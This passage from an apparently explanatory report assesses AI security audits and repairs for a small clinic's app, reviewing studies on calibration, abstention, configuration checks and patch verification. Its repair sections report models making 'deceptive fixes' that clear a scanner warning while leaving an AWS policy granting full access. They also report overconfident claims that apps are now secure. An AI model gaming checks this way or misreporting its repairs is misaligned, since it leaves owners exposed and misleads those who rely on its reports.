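A simpler tool shows the same problem. Suppose 600 of 1,000 apps are secure, and a tool answers "60% likely secure" every time without reading any code. An app's owner learns only how common secure apps are. Yet the tool's calibration error, overconfidence gap and False Trust rate are all zero, and its Brier score of 0.24 is no worse than that of the AI in the worked example, which did read the code.

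The tool lacks discrimination, the ability to give secure programs higher scores than insecure ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen secure program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen insecure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Good calibration can hide poor discrimination in less obvious cases. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned first at the highest temperature, its overconfidence gap was only 0.03 and its False Trust rate was under 1%. Its Brier score was 0.12, but 12% of its programs at that temperature were secure, so answering "12%" every time would have scored about 0.11. The model had become more cautious about all its programs, and its confidence scores were no more accurate overall than that constant answer.

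A vendor can also correct the numbers afterwards. In the worked example, replacing every "95%" with "75%" and every "75%" with "60%" would reduce the calibration error from 0.18 to zero. The False Trust rate would also fall to zero, because no verdict would reach 80%. But the same 31 insecure programs would still be called "secure", and the Brier score would be 0.21, almost the same as for answering "69%" every time. The correction can't help an owner tell a secure site from an insecure one, but it is still worth making, since an owner who reads "75%" may hire a developer where one who reads "95%" would not.

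Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, found this pattern in seven models trained to label C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean. The models were right only 60% to 64% of the time, and some of the 13 uncertainty scores they tested had calibration errors of nearly 0.5. Recalibration usually cut the error sharply, for example from 0.13 to 0.02 for one score from the CodeBERT model.

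The researchers measured discrimination by removing the least certain answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers at each step. CodeBERT scored about 0.75 both before and after recalibration. Because the model was right 63% of the time, random confidence scores would have given about 0.63 and perfect ones about 0.92, so its confidence contained some information. Recalibration added none because it rescales the scores without changing the order of the answers, which leaves confident wrong answers near the top of the list.

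### Scores that should reveal a doubtful verdict

Other tests of uncertainty scores on vulnerability detection have mostly found weak signals. *UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) collected 29 such scores and tested them with two old models on the set of functions that Rathnasuriya and Yang used. It measured the correlation between each score and whether the model was right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For CodeBERT, the usual scores based only on the model's own output reached 0.11 to 0.13, and scores based on how much repeated runs varied were close to zero. The strongest correlation, 0.95, is misleading because it comes largely from scores that compare the model's output with the true label, which can only be calculated by someone who already has the answer.

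How well a model tells insecure code from secure code also depends on how similar the two are. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports tests of small models that score single functions. One model had an AUC of 0.73 at distinguishing vulnerable functions from unrelated harmless ones, but only 0.56 at distinguishing them from their own repaired versions. A function from a widely used data-handling library scored 0.307 with its flaw and 0.294 after the repair. The model may therefore be mostly recognizing the kinds of function that tend to be risky, rather than detecting whether a particular function is vulnerable.

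The same tests show why a raw score means little without calibration. With the cut-off at 0.5, one model flagged 84% of the harmless functions, while another flagged nothing. A user who saw a score of 0.4 from each would have no reason to read them the same way.

Most owners see only prose, so they may look for doubt in the wording. *Beyond prompting* (Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato, 2025), a study from Hamburg University of Technology, tested whether an answer's text gives any such clue. The researchers gave 77 vulnerable Java methods and their 77 repaired versions to GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. They used 40 prompts and repeated each request ten times, for a total of 123,200 answers. Properties of the text such as length and readability did not correlate with whether the verdict was right, and the models answered with "uniform confidence" either way.

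The researchers judged confidence from the text rather than asking for probabilities, and both main models are long out of date. Still, their result gives the clinic owner a reason not to treat a long, fluent explanation as a sign that the verdict is sound.

### What is known about leading models

No one appears to have published a measurement of how well the stated confidence of leading 2026 models matches their accuracy when they judge whether code is secure. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

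Some recent models score well when they state their confidence on general questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would score about 0.19. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was one of Google's newest. An owner therefore can't assume that a newer model states its confidence more accurately. The questions also had four fixed options, while an auditor has to search for flaws that nobody has listed.

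Results are poor on coding tasks, which are closer to an audit. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks in real projects. A second agent using the same model then read each patch and the surrounding code and estimated the chance that the patch worked, without being able to run it.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate | AUC |
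|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and barely better than chance at separating working patches from failed ones. Agents that estimated the probability of success before any work began had less information but slightly better AUCs, between 0.53 and 0.64. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes an agent stop considering how hard the task was.

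The agent's estimates were better calibrated when it was asked to find bugs first. In one case, a reviewer gave a failed one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The change looked reasonable, but an agent told to look for problems noticed that a later step would drop the new information, and gave it 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed patches given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%.

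Asking GPT to find bugs lowered its confidence by about the same amount for working patches (0.11) and failed ones (0.12), so the request didn't help it tell them apart. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more on the failed patches, so the request may have helped them, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If three chatbots give an owner the same confident answer, their agreement may reflect little more than a shared tendency.

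Overconfidence can also produce false alarms. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) had models audit tests of trading strategies on past data, some with a planted flaw and some sound. When models stated confidence above 85%, 35% of their judgements on sound tests were false alarms. Among models that flagged nearly every flaw, false alarms on sound tests ranged from 0 in 48 to 38 in 48. The tests were financial, but the task has the same structure as a security audit.

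*RuleForge* (2026) comes closest to a security measurement. It compares a model's confidence with its accuracy in judging rules that detect attacks on websites. The sample was small, and the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the rules, not the websites.

Yang and colleagues had current models attach a confidence level to each finding when they reviewed changes through Claude Code, but did not report whether the levels were accurate. Their study also provides some indirect evidence from Claude Opus 5.5, which judged whether each report described the known flaw and stated its confidence in each ruling. That confidence was never low. The researchers checked 25 rulings in which another judging model disagreed with Opus, and sided against Opus in four. That is a respectable record on the hardest cases, but the stated confidence did little to show which four rulings were wrong.

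Even if those levels were well calibrated, they would not help with a clean verdict. Both that experiment and Anthropic's own scan attach confidence to findings, so if a report had none, the statement that matters most to the clinic owner, the clean verdict itself, would come with no confidence figure.

### When a model should decline to answer

A model could decline to answer when it can't determine whether a site is secure, and leave the decision to someone else. Researchers call this abstention, and they judge it by how many cases the model still answers and how often those answers are right. If the AI in the worked example declined to give the 40 verdicts it made with 75% confidence, it would answer 60 of 100 cases, and the share of wrong answers would fall from 31% to 25%. This is a small gain for turning away two fifths of its users, and it is small because the AI's confidence does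 little to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

Better confidence scores make abstention more useful. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes a system in which a code model answers only above a set confidence and passes other cases to a second check, such as a static analyser. In early results on predicting whether programs contain ordinary defects, two models were right more than 90% of the time when they answered only the 80% of cases they were most certain about. In the researchers' other study, the same models were right 78% to 80% of the time on all cases in a similar task. Nobody has yet shown a gain of that size for security verdicts. The proposal also depends on the second check being able to settle the doubtful cases, and a static analyser often can't determine whether an access rule suits the clinic.

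Training a model to abstain may help less than it seems to. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), models trained this way score better mostly because they answer more questions correctly, not because they are better at choosing when to decline.

Missing information ought to be the clearest reason for an AI to abstain, for instance when the clinic owner pastes in the booking page but not the database rules. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the better models recognised questions they couldn't know the answer to, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day, and stated about 25% confidence. But the prompt asked for a probability, and those questions were obviously unanswerable, whereas a question about whether an app is secure looks answerable from whatever code is on the screen. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve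 LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models given too little context tended to answer wrongly instead of declining.

Abstention can also look exactly like a clean verdict. Yang and colleagues attribute most of Codex Security's lower recall to abstaining, which in their test meant returning an empty report. An agent could return one because it found nothing suspicious or because it dropped an uncertain finding, and they did not separate the two cases. The clinic owner would probably read both as "secure".

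Llama-2 often gave no direct verdict, and Hinrichs and colleagues similarly recommend treating ambiguous responses as "Not Vulnerable" because that better suits developers' needs. This spares developers from investigating vague warnings, but a non-expert would see "Not Vulnerable" when the model had not reached a verdict.

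## Tests on configuration files and settings

Most of the tests so far used program code, where the flaw is in the text the model reads. With settings, the text can be correct while the system is insecure. A configuration file describes how someone wanted a system to be set up, but the live system may differ because somebody changed a setting in a control panel or never applied the latest version of the file. The file also may not record what the owner intended, such as whether receptionists at the clinic should be allowed to read patients' complaints.

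Checking that the patient table has a rule wouldn't reveal the clinic's flaw, because the table does have one. *Compliance in Databases* (2026) describes row-level security as adding a rule's condition to every request for data. If the condition were that a record must belong to the person asking, a patient who removed the page's filter would still see only their own records. The clinic's condition is only that the person has logged in, so a patient who removes the filter can see other patients' records.

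The clinic's server could also bypass a correct rule. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the BYPASSRLS attribute exempts a role (a kind of database login) from row-level rules. In an example in *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), a model recommends this attribute for trusted jobs such as reports and backups. An AI that sees only the rules can't tell whether the server uses such a role to answer patients' requests.

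### Rules that admit too many people

AI tools often write the access rules too, and they can leave out an essential condition. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model turn 372 plain-English statements about access into rules. A rule counted as correct if it ran, passed a style check, allowed a request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. With a single prompt, 15% of the rules were correct. A procedure that split each statement into parts and tested the resulting rule raised this to 50%.

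Some failures would be obvious, such as a rule that doesn't run. Other rules look complete but give too many people access. When a statement limited access to a record's owner, 60% of the single-prompt rules omitted that condition. A typical error of this kind changes "the assigned nurse" to anyone whose role is nurse. The 60% figure probably comes from few cases, since the percentages reported for such special conditions would fit groups of ten statements or fewer.

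The experiment tested the ability to write rules, not to audit them. But an auditor would have to notice a missing condition in an otherwise complete rule, which is difficult without knowing what the owner wanted.

An agent can get automatic warnings about tables that have no rule at all, but these would not reveal the clinic's flaw. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists the tools that connect an agent to a live database at Supabase, a database hosting service. One of them retrieves security notices, such as a notice about missing row-level rules.

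### General requests and real files

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, measured how many weaknesses models find in infrastructure as code, files that a tool reads to set up servers automatically. They used files for two tools, Ansible and Puppet. Two reviewers read 430 real scripts from GitHub and found a weakness in 341 of them. The study also included 169 insecure snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The weaknesses included passwords written into the file, unencrypted connections and administrator rights given by default.

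GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed each file twice, once with a general request and once with a step-by-step one. The general request was to analyse the code from a security perspective, as a security expert. The step-by-step request was to identify the tool, list the weaknesses typical of that tool, and check the code and its comments for each one.

| Weaknesses found | GPT-4o, general request | GPT-4o, step by step | Gemini, general request | Gemini, step by step |
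|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum snippets | 80% | 88% | 71% | 78% |
| Real scripts | 42% | about 90% | 51% | about 67% |

When given the general request, which resembles "is my app secure?", both models did much worse on real scripts than on snippets. Firouzi and colleagues suggest this is because real scripts contain many variables and other details, while forum snippets are often partial and simplified. A test on short examples can therefore make a model look far better than it would be on an owner's own files.

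The step-by-step request helped GPT-4o more than Gemini. In 75 of the 341 flawed scripts, the weakness was a "suspicious comment", such as a programmer's note that something still needs fixing. Such a comment may help an attacker, but it doesn't give anyone access. The step-by-step request explicitly told the models to check comments, and GPT-4o went from finding 7 of the 75 to 72. If these scripts are excluded, the paper's figures imply that GPT-4o improved from 52% to 88%, but Gemini only from 62% to 67%.

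Some kinds of detection got worse with the step-by-step request. On the forum's Ansible snippets, GPT-4o's detection of administrator rights by default fell from 10 of 16 (62.5%) to 7 (43.8%). Gemini found 59% of the 27 unencrypted connections in real Ansible scripts with the general request and none with the step-by-step one. The first drop is only three snippets, but it involves permissions, as the clinic's flaw does. A prompt that improves detection overall can still make a model miss the weakness that matters to a particular owner.

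Both models are obsolete by late 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Current agents can also open the other files that define a script's variables, which GPT-4o could not do in this test.

### Rule-based scanners as the answer key

Two studies of Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, are more recent but have a different weakness. Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, trained four language models to recognise misconfigured Kubernetes files. They labelled a file as misconfigured if any of three conventional scanners gave a warning, so a flaw that no scanner had a rule for counted as safe.

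On 13,723 whole files, recall was about 50% for all four models. When the researchers split the files into separate objects and added artificial misconfigurations to balance the data, recall rose to 99.9%. This suggests a model does better with small, uniform pieces, but the 99.9% is weak evidence of how well it would do on files as people write them.

All four models scored between 49.7% and 50.8% recall on whole files, but they may not have found half of the flaws. If recall was averaged over flawed and safe files, a model would score about 50% by giving nearly every file the same answer. In that case, the models may have been almost unable to tell flawed files from safe ones.

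The best model missed more flaws in access rules than in other settings, even on the divided files. Ghorab and Saied attribute this to permissions whose reach is not obvious. The model did well on settings that follow a regular pattern, such as memory limits.

They then ran the best model on 2,097 files kept out of the training data. It reported 3,209 misconfigurations, compared with 1,082 from the most productive scanner. They present the difference as an advantage but don't report checking whether the additional findings were real. Their data do show that an owner shouldn't rely on one scanner. The three scanners together found 1,686 different problems, so even the most productive one missed more than a third of them.

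*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) tested whether models could correct faulty files. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 44% of cases when it received only the file and in 90% when it was also told the type of misconfiguration. The gap doesn't measure detection alone, because 30% of the corrections made from the file alone were not valid files. It is still consistent with the results on real scripts, where models also did better when the request told them more about what to look for.

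The same study shows why counting misconfigurations is a poor way to measure danger. The scanners found 14,375 different misconfigurations in 10,000 public files, but rated 60% as low severity and only 1.5% as high. A tool could find nearly all of them and still miss most of the serious ones. Ghorab and colleagues add that severity depends on where a setting applies. A permission that is harmless in one closed-off part of a system can be catastrophic when it applies to the whole system.

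### Predicting who gets access

A more direct test of an access rule is to ask whether it would allow a particular request. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) did this with 587 policies for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider. An AWS policy is a list of rules that allow or deny actions, and a request succeeds if at least one rule allows it and none denies it.

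One example is a musician who wants to publish a few songs from a private file store. The access policy has two rules. The first lets everyone read every file, and the second denies everyone access to every file except the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. Together they do what the musician wants. A reviewer who read only the first rule would raise a false alarm, and a mistake in the list of exceptions could expose private files without making the policy look any different.

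For each policy, a model had to predict the outcome of 20 requests, 10 that the policy allowed and 10 that it denied. The models that reason before answering were right 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet their explanations of the policies were fluent and stable. When a model explained a policy, rebuilt it from that explanation and then explained the rebuilt policy, the two explanations were 91% to 96% similar. The best model, Grok 3, dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, a clear description of a rule doesn't assure the clinic owner that the model can correctly predict whom the rule admits.

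Software can calculate which requests a policy allows, so a model doesn't have to predict them. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that calculates the full set and uses a language model only to make the result readable. If the readable version differs too much from the calculated one, the tool shows the calculated one. In a test with users, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

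The calculation shows what a policy permits, but somebody must still compare that with what the owner intended. Vatsa and colleagues point out that an administrator who can state the intended access completely does not need a language model to write the policy, because existing tools can translate the statement, and that if the statement is vague, there is nothing definite to check the policy against. An audit also needs a definite statement of what the owner intended, although a small clinic can probably write down who may read what on one page.

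### Firewalls, routers and accounts

There is much less evidence about firewalls and home networks. A firewall decides which connections may enter or leave a network. *Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) explains that whether a firewall is set up correctly depends on details such as the order of its rules and the system's defaults, so reading one rule alone can be misleading. However, that paper is about writing rules, not auditing them. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tests models on 231 misconfigured networks, but the networks are large and the task is to repair them. No published test appears to have measured how often an AI notices a bad setting in someone's actual router, phone or email account.

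Researchers have instead graded the advice chatbots give. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024), security researchers rated 900 answers from GPT-4 to questions that ordinary users might ask. They found 73% fully accurate and 68% fully thorough. On Wi-Fi and networks, 87% of the answers were accurate but only 67% were thorough, and on smart devices the figures were 89% and 63%. These groups contained only 46 and 19 questions, but in both, answers were more often incomplete than inaccurate.

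Omissions matter most when the user wants to know whether a network is secure. Prakash and colleagues asked three models how to secure smart devices at home, and none suggested WPA2 or WPA3, the usual standards for encrypting Wi-Fi. An owner who followed every step could still have poorly protected Wi-Fi. The most common fault, recorded 169 times across the three models, was wrong or incomplete instructions for menus, but a user who can't find the described menu at least knows that something is wrong.

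These models are old too, but a newer test shows that the problem persists. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) put each of 450 questions from Reddit posts to 18 models five times. An AI grader scored the answers against checklists written by experts. The average score was 82%, with 80% for questions about accounts and 81% for those about security tools such as antivirus programs and firewalls. But 14% of all answers scored below 65%, as did 7% of those from GPT 5.0, the best model. The scores also cover tone and clarity, so a low one doesn't always mean that the advice was unsafe.

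A correct but incomplete answer can give false reassurance. In one question, a user asked about copying a file into an encrypted vault and deleting it securely. The models' answers were correct about the value of a vault but often didn't mention that the original file stays where it was, so the user might not realise that an unprotected copy remained. The average score on this question was 53%.

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. Kim and colleagues made each request ten times and got mostly good answers, but two answers that both scored at least 9 out of 10 could still differ on a setting. When asked which file permissions to use on Linux, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended stricter ones for private data in one run and kept the looser defaults in another. Consistent advice can also be poor. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models but reached the researchers'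 threshold for a good answer on only 47% of the requests.

People don't reliably notice bad advice about settings. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 participants to set up a Windows computer with a chatbot's help. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a version trained to give harmful advice, such as opening unnecessary ports (numbered entry points for network connections) in the firewall. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The study doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot gives such advice, but it suggests that users would often miss it, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

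### A pasted file, a live account and an outside test

How much an AI can establish about a setting depends heavily on its access. The table applies this to the clinic's patient records.

| What the AI can use | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted file of database rules | That a rule, as written, admits every logged-in user | Whether the live database uses that rule, and whether another setting overrides it |
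| Read access to the live database account | Which rules are in force, which tables have none and which roles are exempt | What the owner intended, and which role the clinic's server uses if that is set elsewhere |
| Requests to the live site from two test patients' accounts | Whether one patient received the other's record | What would happen with requests that nobody tried |

A pasted file is better for finding a flaw than for ruling one out. If it contains a rule that admits everyone, the owner can ask a developer about that specific rule. If the rule looks right, the live system may still behave differently. According to *SkyEye* (2025), a user's actual permissions on AWS depend on several layers of policy, including limits set for the whole organisation and for the current session. A single file can't show their combined effect. *TerraProbe* (2026) recommends that checks on AI repairs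 to cloud settings test the resulting permissions and not just the form of the file.

Read access to the account removes much of this uncertainty, but the owner has to limit it carefully. The tools listed in *Vibe Code Bench* include one that runs any database command, so an agent with all of them could read patients' complaints or change the data. It is safer to give the agent a login that can see the rules but not the records, or a copy of the database with invented patients. The copy must have the same rules and roles as the original, or the agent will be auditing a different system.

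A test from outside measures the combined effect of the rules, the roles and the server, so the tester doesn't need to know how they interact. An internet scan of a home router can show which ports accept connections, but it usually can't show whether the Wi-Fi uses strong encryption or whether the router still has its factory password. The owner has to check those in the router's menus.

None of these results stays valid forever. A developer may switch off a rule while fixing something else, and permissions can become too broad even if nobody changes them. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) explains that cloud providers keep dividing broad permissions into narrower ones. A policy that granted the least access available when it was written can later grant more than the app needs if its owner hasn't switched to the narrower ones.

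## Tests of the claim that a flaw has been fixed

If the clinic owner asks the AI to fix the flaws it found, the AI may end the audit by saying "I have fixed the issues, and your app is now secure". This second verdict can be wrong even if the audit found every flaw. A repair can leave the flaw in place, add a new one, or break something that worked.

Failed repairs add to the flaws that an audit misses. Suppose a site has five serious flaws, the audit finds four of them, and each repair has a 60% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all four repairs work is only 13%, and on average 2.6 of the five flaws stay open. The AI's confidence in a repair is weak evidence that it worked, since Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were barely better than chance at telling working patches from failed ones.

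### When the warning disappears

The easiest check on a repair is to run the scanner again and see whether the warning has gone. *TerraProbe* compares this check with four others. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to repair configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud services from such files. For each repair, they gave the model one warning from a rule-based scanner and asked for the smallest change that would deal with it. Of the 96 repairs, 28 were to files with a planted defect and 68 to files from real projects.

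| Check | Repairs that passed, of 96 |
|---|---|
| The reported warning is gone | 80 (83.3%) |
| The scanner gives no warnings at all | 10 (10.4%) |
| The file is valid | 87 (90.6%) |
| Terraform can work out what it would change | 38 (39.6%) |
| Reviewers can compare the planned result before and after | 37 (38.5%) |

The 10.4% counts only repairs that left a file with no scanner warnings, so a repair could work and still not be counted. The model was told to leave everything else alone, so a file with five warnings could still have four after a perfect repair. But if the AI had said "your app is now secure" after any of the other 86 repairs, the remaining warnings would have contradicted it. Much of the drop in the last two rows came from the test setup, which lacked outside components that many real projects need.

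Human reviewers then examined in detail the 37 repairs they could compare. All 23 repairs of planted defects were sound. Of the 14 real-world repairs, 3 were sound, 1 had not removed the warning, and 10 (71.4%) had removed the warning but left the flaw in place. With so few cases, the margin of error on that percentage runs from 45% to 88%, and nine of the ten failures involved the same scanner rule. When the researchers supplied substitutes for missing components, they could judge another 31 real-world repairs, none of which had removed the warning but left the flaw. Across both groups of real-world repairs, 10 of 45 (22%) failed this way. The experiment shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how common it is.

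In one of the ten cases, an access policy for Amazon's file storage had a rule that allowed every action on every file store. The scanner warned about the rule's asterisk, which stands for "everything". The model split the rule into one that named a specific file store and another that kept the asterisk in a place that, according to the paper, the scanner's check did not cover. The warning disappeared and the file remained valid, but the second rule alone still gave access to everything.

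The paper calls such repairs "deceptive fixes", although there was no evidence that the model intended to deceive anyone. The model's instructions included the text of the warning but not the reason for it. The researchers suggest that stating what the repair must prevent would help, but they did not test this. A scanner warning that the original file didn't trigger is an easy sign to check for. Nine of the ten repairs produced one, but so did 10 of the 23 sound repairs of planted defects, so a new warning is a reason to look closer and doesn't prove that a repair failed.

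GPT-4o left the flaw in place in 9 of its 14 comparable real-world repairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 14. All three models are old by late 2026, and the researchers allowed each only one attempt, with no chance to test its work. A current agent can run the scanner and try again, but if its only goal is to clear the warning, it could still stop at a repair like the one above.

### A dispute over complex flaws

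A larger study used newer models and harder flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including Chrome and the Linux kernel. The researchers varied the prompts and working conditions and collected 6,480 patches, but excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official repair.

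Of the rest, 26.0% fixed the flaw completely without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw unfixed, introduced a new one, or both. An owner who cares only about security would therefore have got a good result in about 46% of cases.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet write in the study's original paper, *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, that they deliberately chose flaws whose official repairs involved several files, functions or routes through the code. Simpler flaws may be much easier to repair. CyberScoop quotes Tim Jarret of the security company Veracode as saying that automated tools can easily patch some flaws that let typed input run as a database command. He says flaws that let an attacker plant a script in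 a page may need a person or more context. The clinic's flaw could be easy or hard to repair. If one database rule is too broad, the repair may be a single added condition. If the server fetches patients' records with full privileges in twenty places, the AI has to find and correct all twenty.

In a reply that Wheeler summarises, the security company Trail of Bits objected that the agents were told in some prompts to apply the wrong repair or were forbidden to test their work, and that the study used only the default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also found that 86% of the patches it reviewed (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw.

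The effect of the faulty prompts is hard to determine. According to 1Password, the share of complete repairs without side effects was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, so removing the bad prompts would improve the result only slightly. But TechRadar reported the figure for good guidance as 65% in *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. 1Password does not explain the difference in its updated post, though it acknowledges that the study's constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

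The grading is another weak point, because the two models graded the patches, including their own. The researchers averaged the two models' grades because the models differed in how they judged their own work. The 26.0% figure is therefore based largely on AI verdicts. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique, adds that the study never measured how often people repair such flaws correctly. In the two programs where this can be checked from the paper, the first human repair was also defective.

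Some of the critics have interests of their own. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, points out arithmetic errors and missing citations in the FLAWED paper. Hussain also notes that Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in a patching project, had previously employed all of the paper's authors. Hussain also once worked there.

### Why one blocked attack is only an upper bound

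The 86% and the 26.0% measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. A complete repair blocks the supplied attack, but many incomplete ones do too, so the share of patches that block it is only an upper limit on the share that are complete. The true share may be far lower. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits warned about this itself.

At the clinic, the original attack is a request with the patient filter removed. Suppose the AI "fixes" this by making the server reject any request without a filter. The original attack now fails, but a patient can put another patient's number in the filter and get that person's record, because the database's rule still admits everyone with a login.

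*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on repairing 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. For each flaw, the agents were given one input that made the program fail, which they could use to test their repairs. The researchers then used fuzzers to generate more inputs that triggered the same flaw, and harmless inputs that should work normally. A repair counted as complete only if it stopped all the attacks, handled the harmless inputs as a correctly repaired version would, and passed the project's own tests.

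| Agent and model | Blocked the supplied attack | Blocked the variants too | Also kept normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |

Nearly all of the best agent's repairs passed the first test, but about four in ten of those that passed failed a later one. For 67 of the 213 flaws, no agent produced a complete repair. These flaws are harder than average because the researchers chose ones whose cause lay away from where the program crashed. They also altered the surrounding code, because on an older benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' published repairs and may have been memorized. The clinic's site has no published repair that an AI could have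 memorized.

A repair can pass the first test and still be wrong, as an example from mruby, software that runs Ruby programs, shows. One part of mruby translates a program and another runs it. When a function receives 15 or more inputs, the translator should pack them into a list, but a wrong number in its code sometimes left 15 inputs unpacked. The part that runs the program was written to receive a list, so it treated an ordinary value as one and read from the wrong place in memory.

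The developers corrected the number. The agent instead added a check, just before the point where the program crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the supplied attack, but similar functions lacked this check and still failed. If the first input happened to be a list, the program passed the new check and continued with the wrong inputs, without an error message.

1Password saw the same pattern in more than a third of the patches that it counted as closing the flaw. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into programs, user input could reach a component that runs it as a command. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, whereas a sound repair would replace the component with a restricted version that no choice of characters could get past.

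Giving an agent the test results helps it correct its mistakes, but it also makes those tests weaker evidence that the flaw is fixed. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, each agent got up to three attempts, and after a failure it received the error output from the project's tests or the replayed attack. An agent working this way keeps changing the code until those particular checks pass, so the owner learns more from a check the agent has not seen.

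### Repairs guided by the model's own doubts

Siddiq and colleagues also tested whether an AI could use its own uncertainty to decide what to repair. They recalibrated each model's confidence in its own programs and sent the low-confidence programs back to the model for repeated repair. Security improved only slightly, and the repairs frequently broke programs that had worked.

The result depended on the kind of change required. Some flaws need only an extra check, such as a limit on the length of an input. Others require replacing an unsafe function, such as one that loads saved data in a format that can also carry commands, and the models rarely did this. Explicitly permitting larger changes to the code or showing the models secure examples had limited benefit.

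Another limitation is that the method sends back only the programs the model doubts. A flaw in code that the model confidently considers secure never reaches the repair step, however good the repairs are. A current agent may repair more than those models did, but an owner who asks it to "fix anything you're not sure about" is still relying on the AI's own doubt.

### Checks the owner can run or commission

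The most direct check is to replay the original attack. Before the repair, the owner or a hired developer uses one test patient's login to fetch a second test patient's record. If the request doesn't work then, its failure after the repair isn't evidence that the flaw was fixed. The owner should save the exact request so it can be repeated, and a copy of the unrepaired site in case the repair has to be undone.

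After the repair, the owner must publish the change and repeat the request on the live site. A refusal could still have a cause other than the repair, such as an expired login or a changed address. To rule that out, the tester should also request the first patient's own record in the same way. That request should succeed.

Even then, the test shows only that one attack has failed. A developer can easily extend it by putting the second patient's number in the filter, trying the other tables, and trying to change or delete a record instead of reading it. But these tests don't cover every route, and they can't detect a new flaw that the repair introduced elsewhere.

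A fresh audit by a different model may find such a flaw, because it can read the changed code and its surroundings. The owner should give it both versions of the code, say that one patient must never reach another's record, and ask whether any route remains. The owner should also ask whether the change removes the cause or only blocks the reported request. It is better not to mention that another AI has fixed the problem, since models tend to accept false assurances. If the second model describes a remaining route, the owner can give that description to a developer. If it finds nothing, it may still have missed a route, as with any clean verdict, and the two models may share blind spots.

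The owner can test the features without technical help. A patient should still be able to log in, book, cancel and see their own appointments, and staff should still see everyone's. This catches a repair that locks everybody out, which would pass every attack test. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, 22.5% of the best agent's repairs blocked all the attacks but failed the tests of normal behaviour. Feature tests can't show that the original flaw is gone, and the owner may overlook a feature that people rarely use, such as a yearly export of records.

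## Observations of real applications and audits in use

Calculating how much assurance a clean verdict gives requires a base rate. Deng and colleagues provide the best available estimate for AI-built apps because they searched live apps for undocumented flaws.

### How common flaws are in AI-built apps

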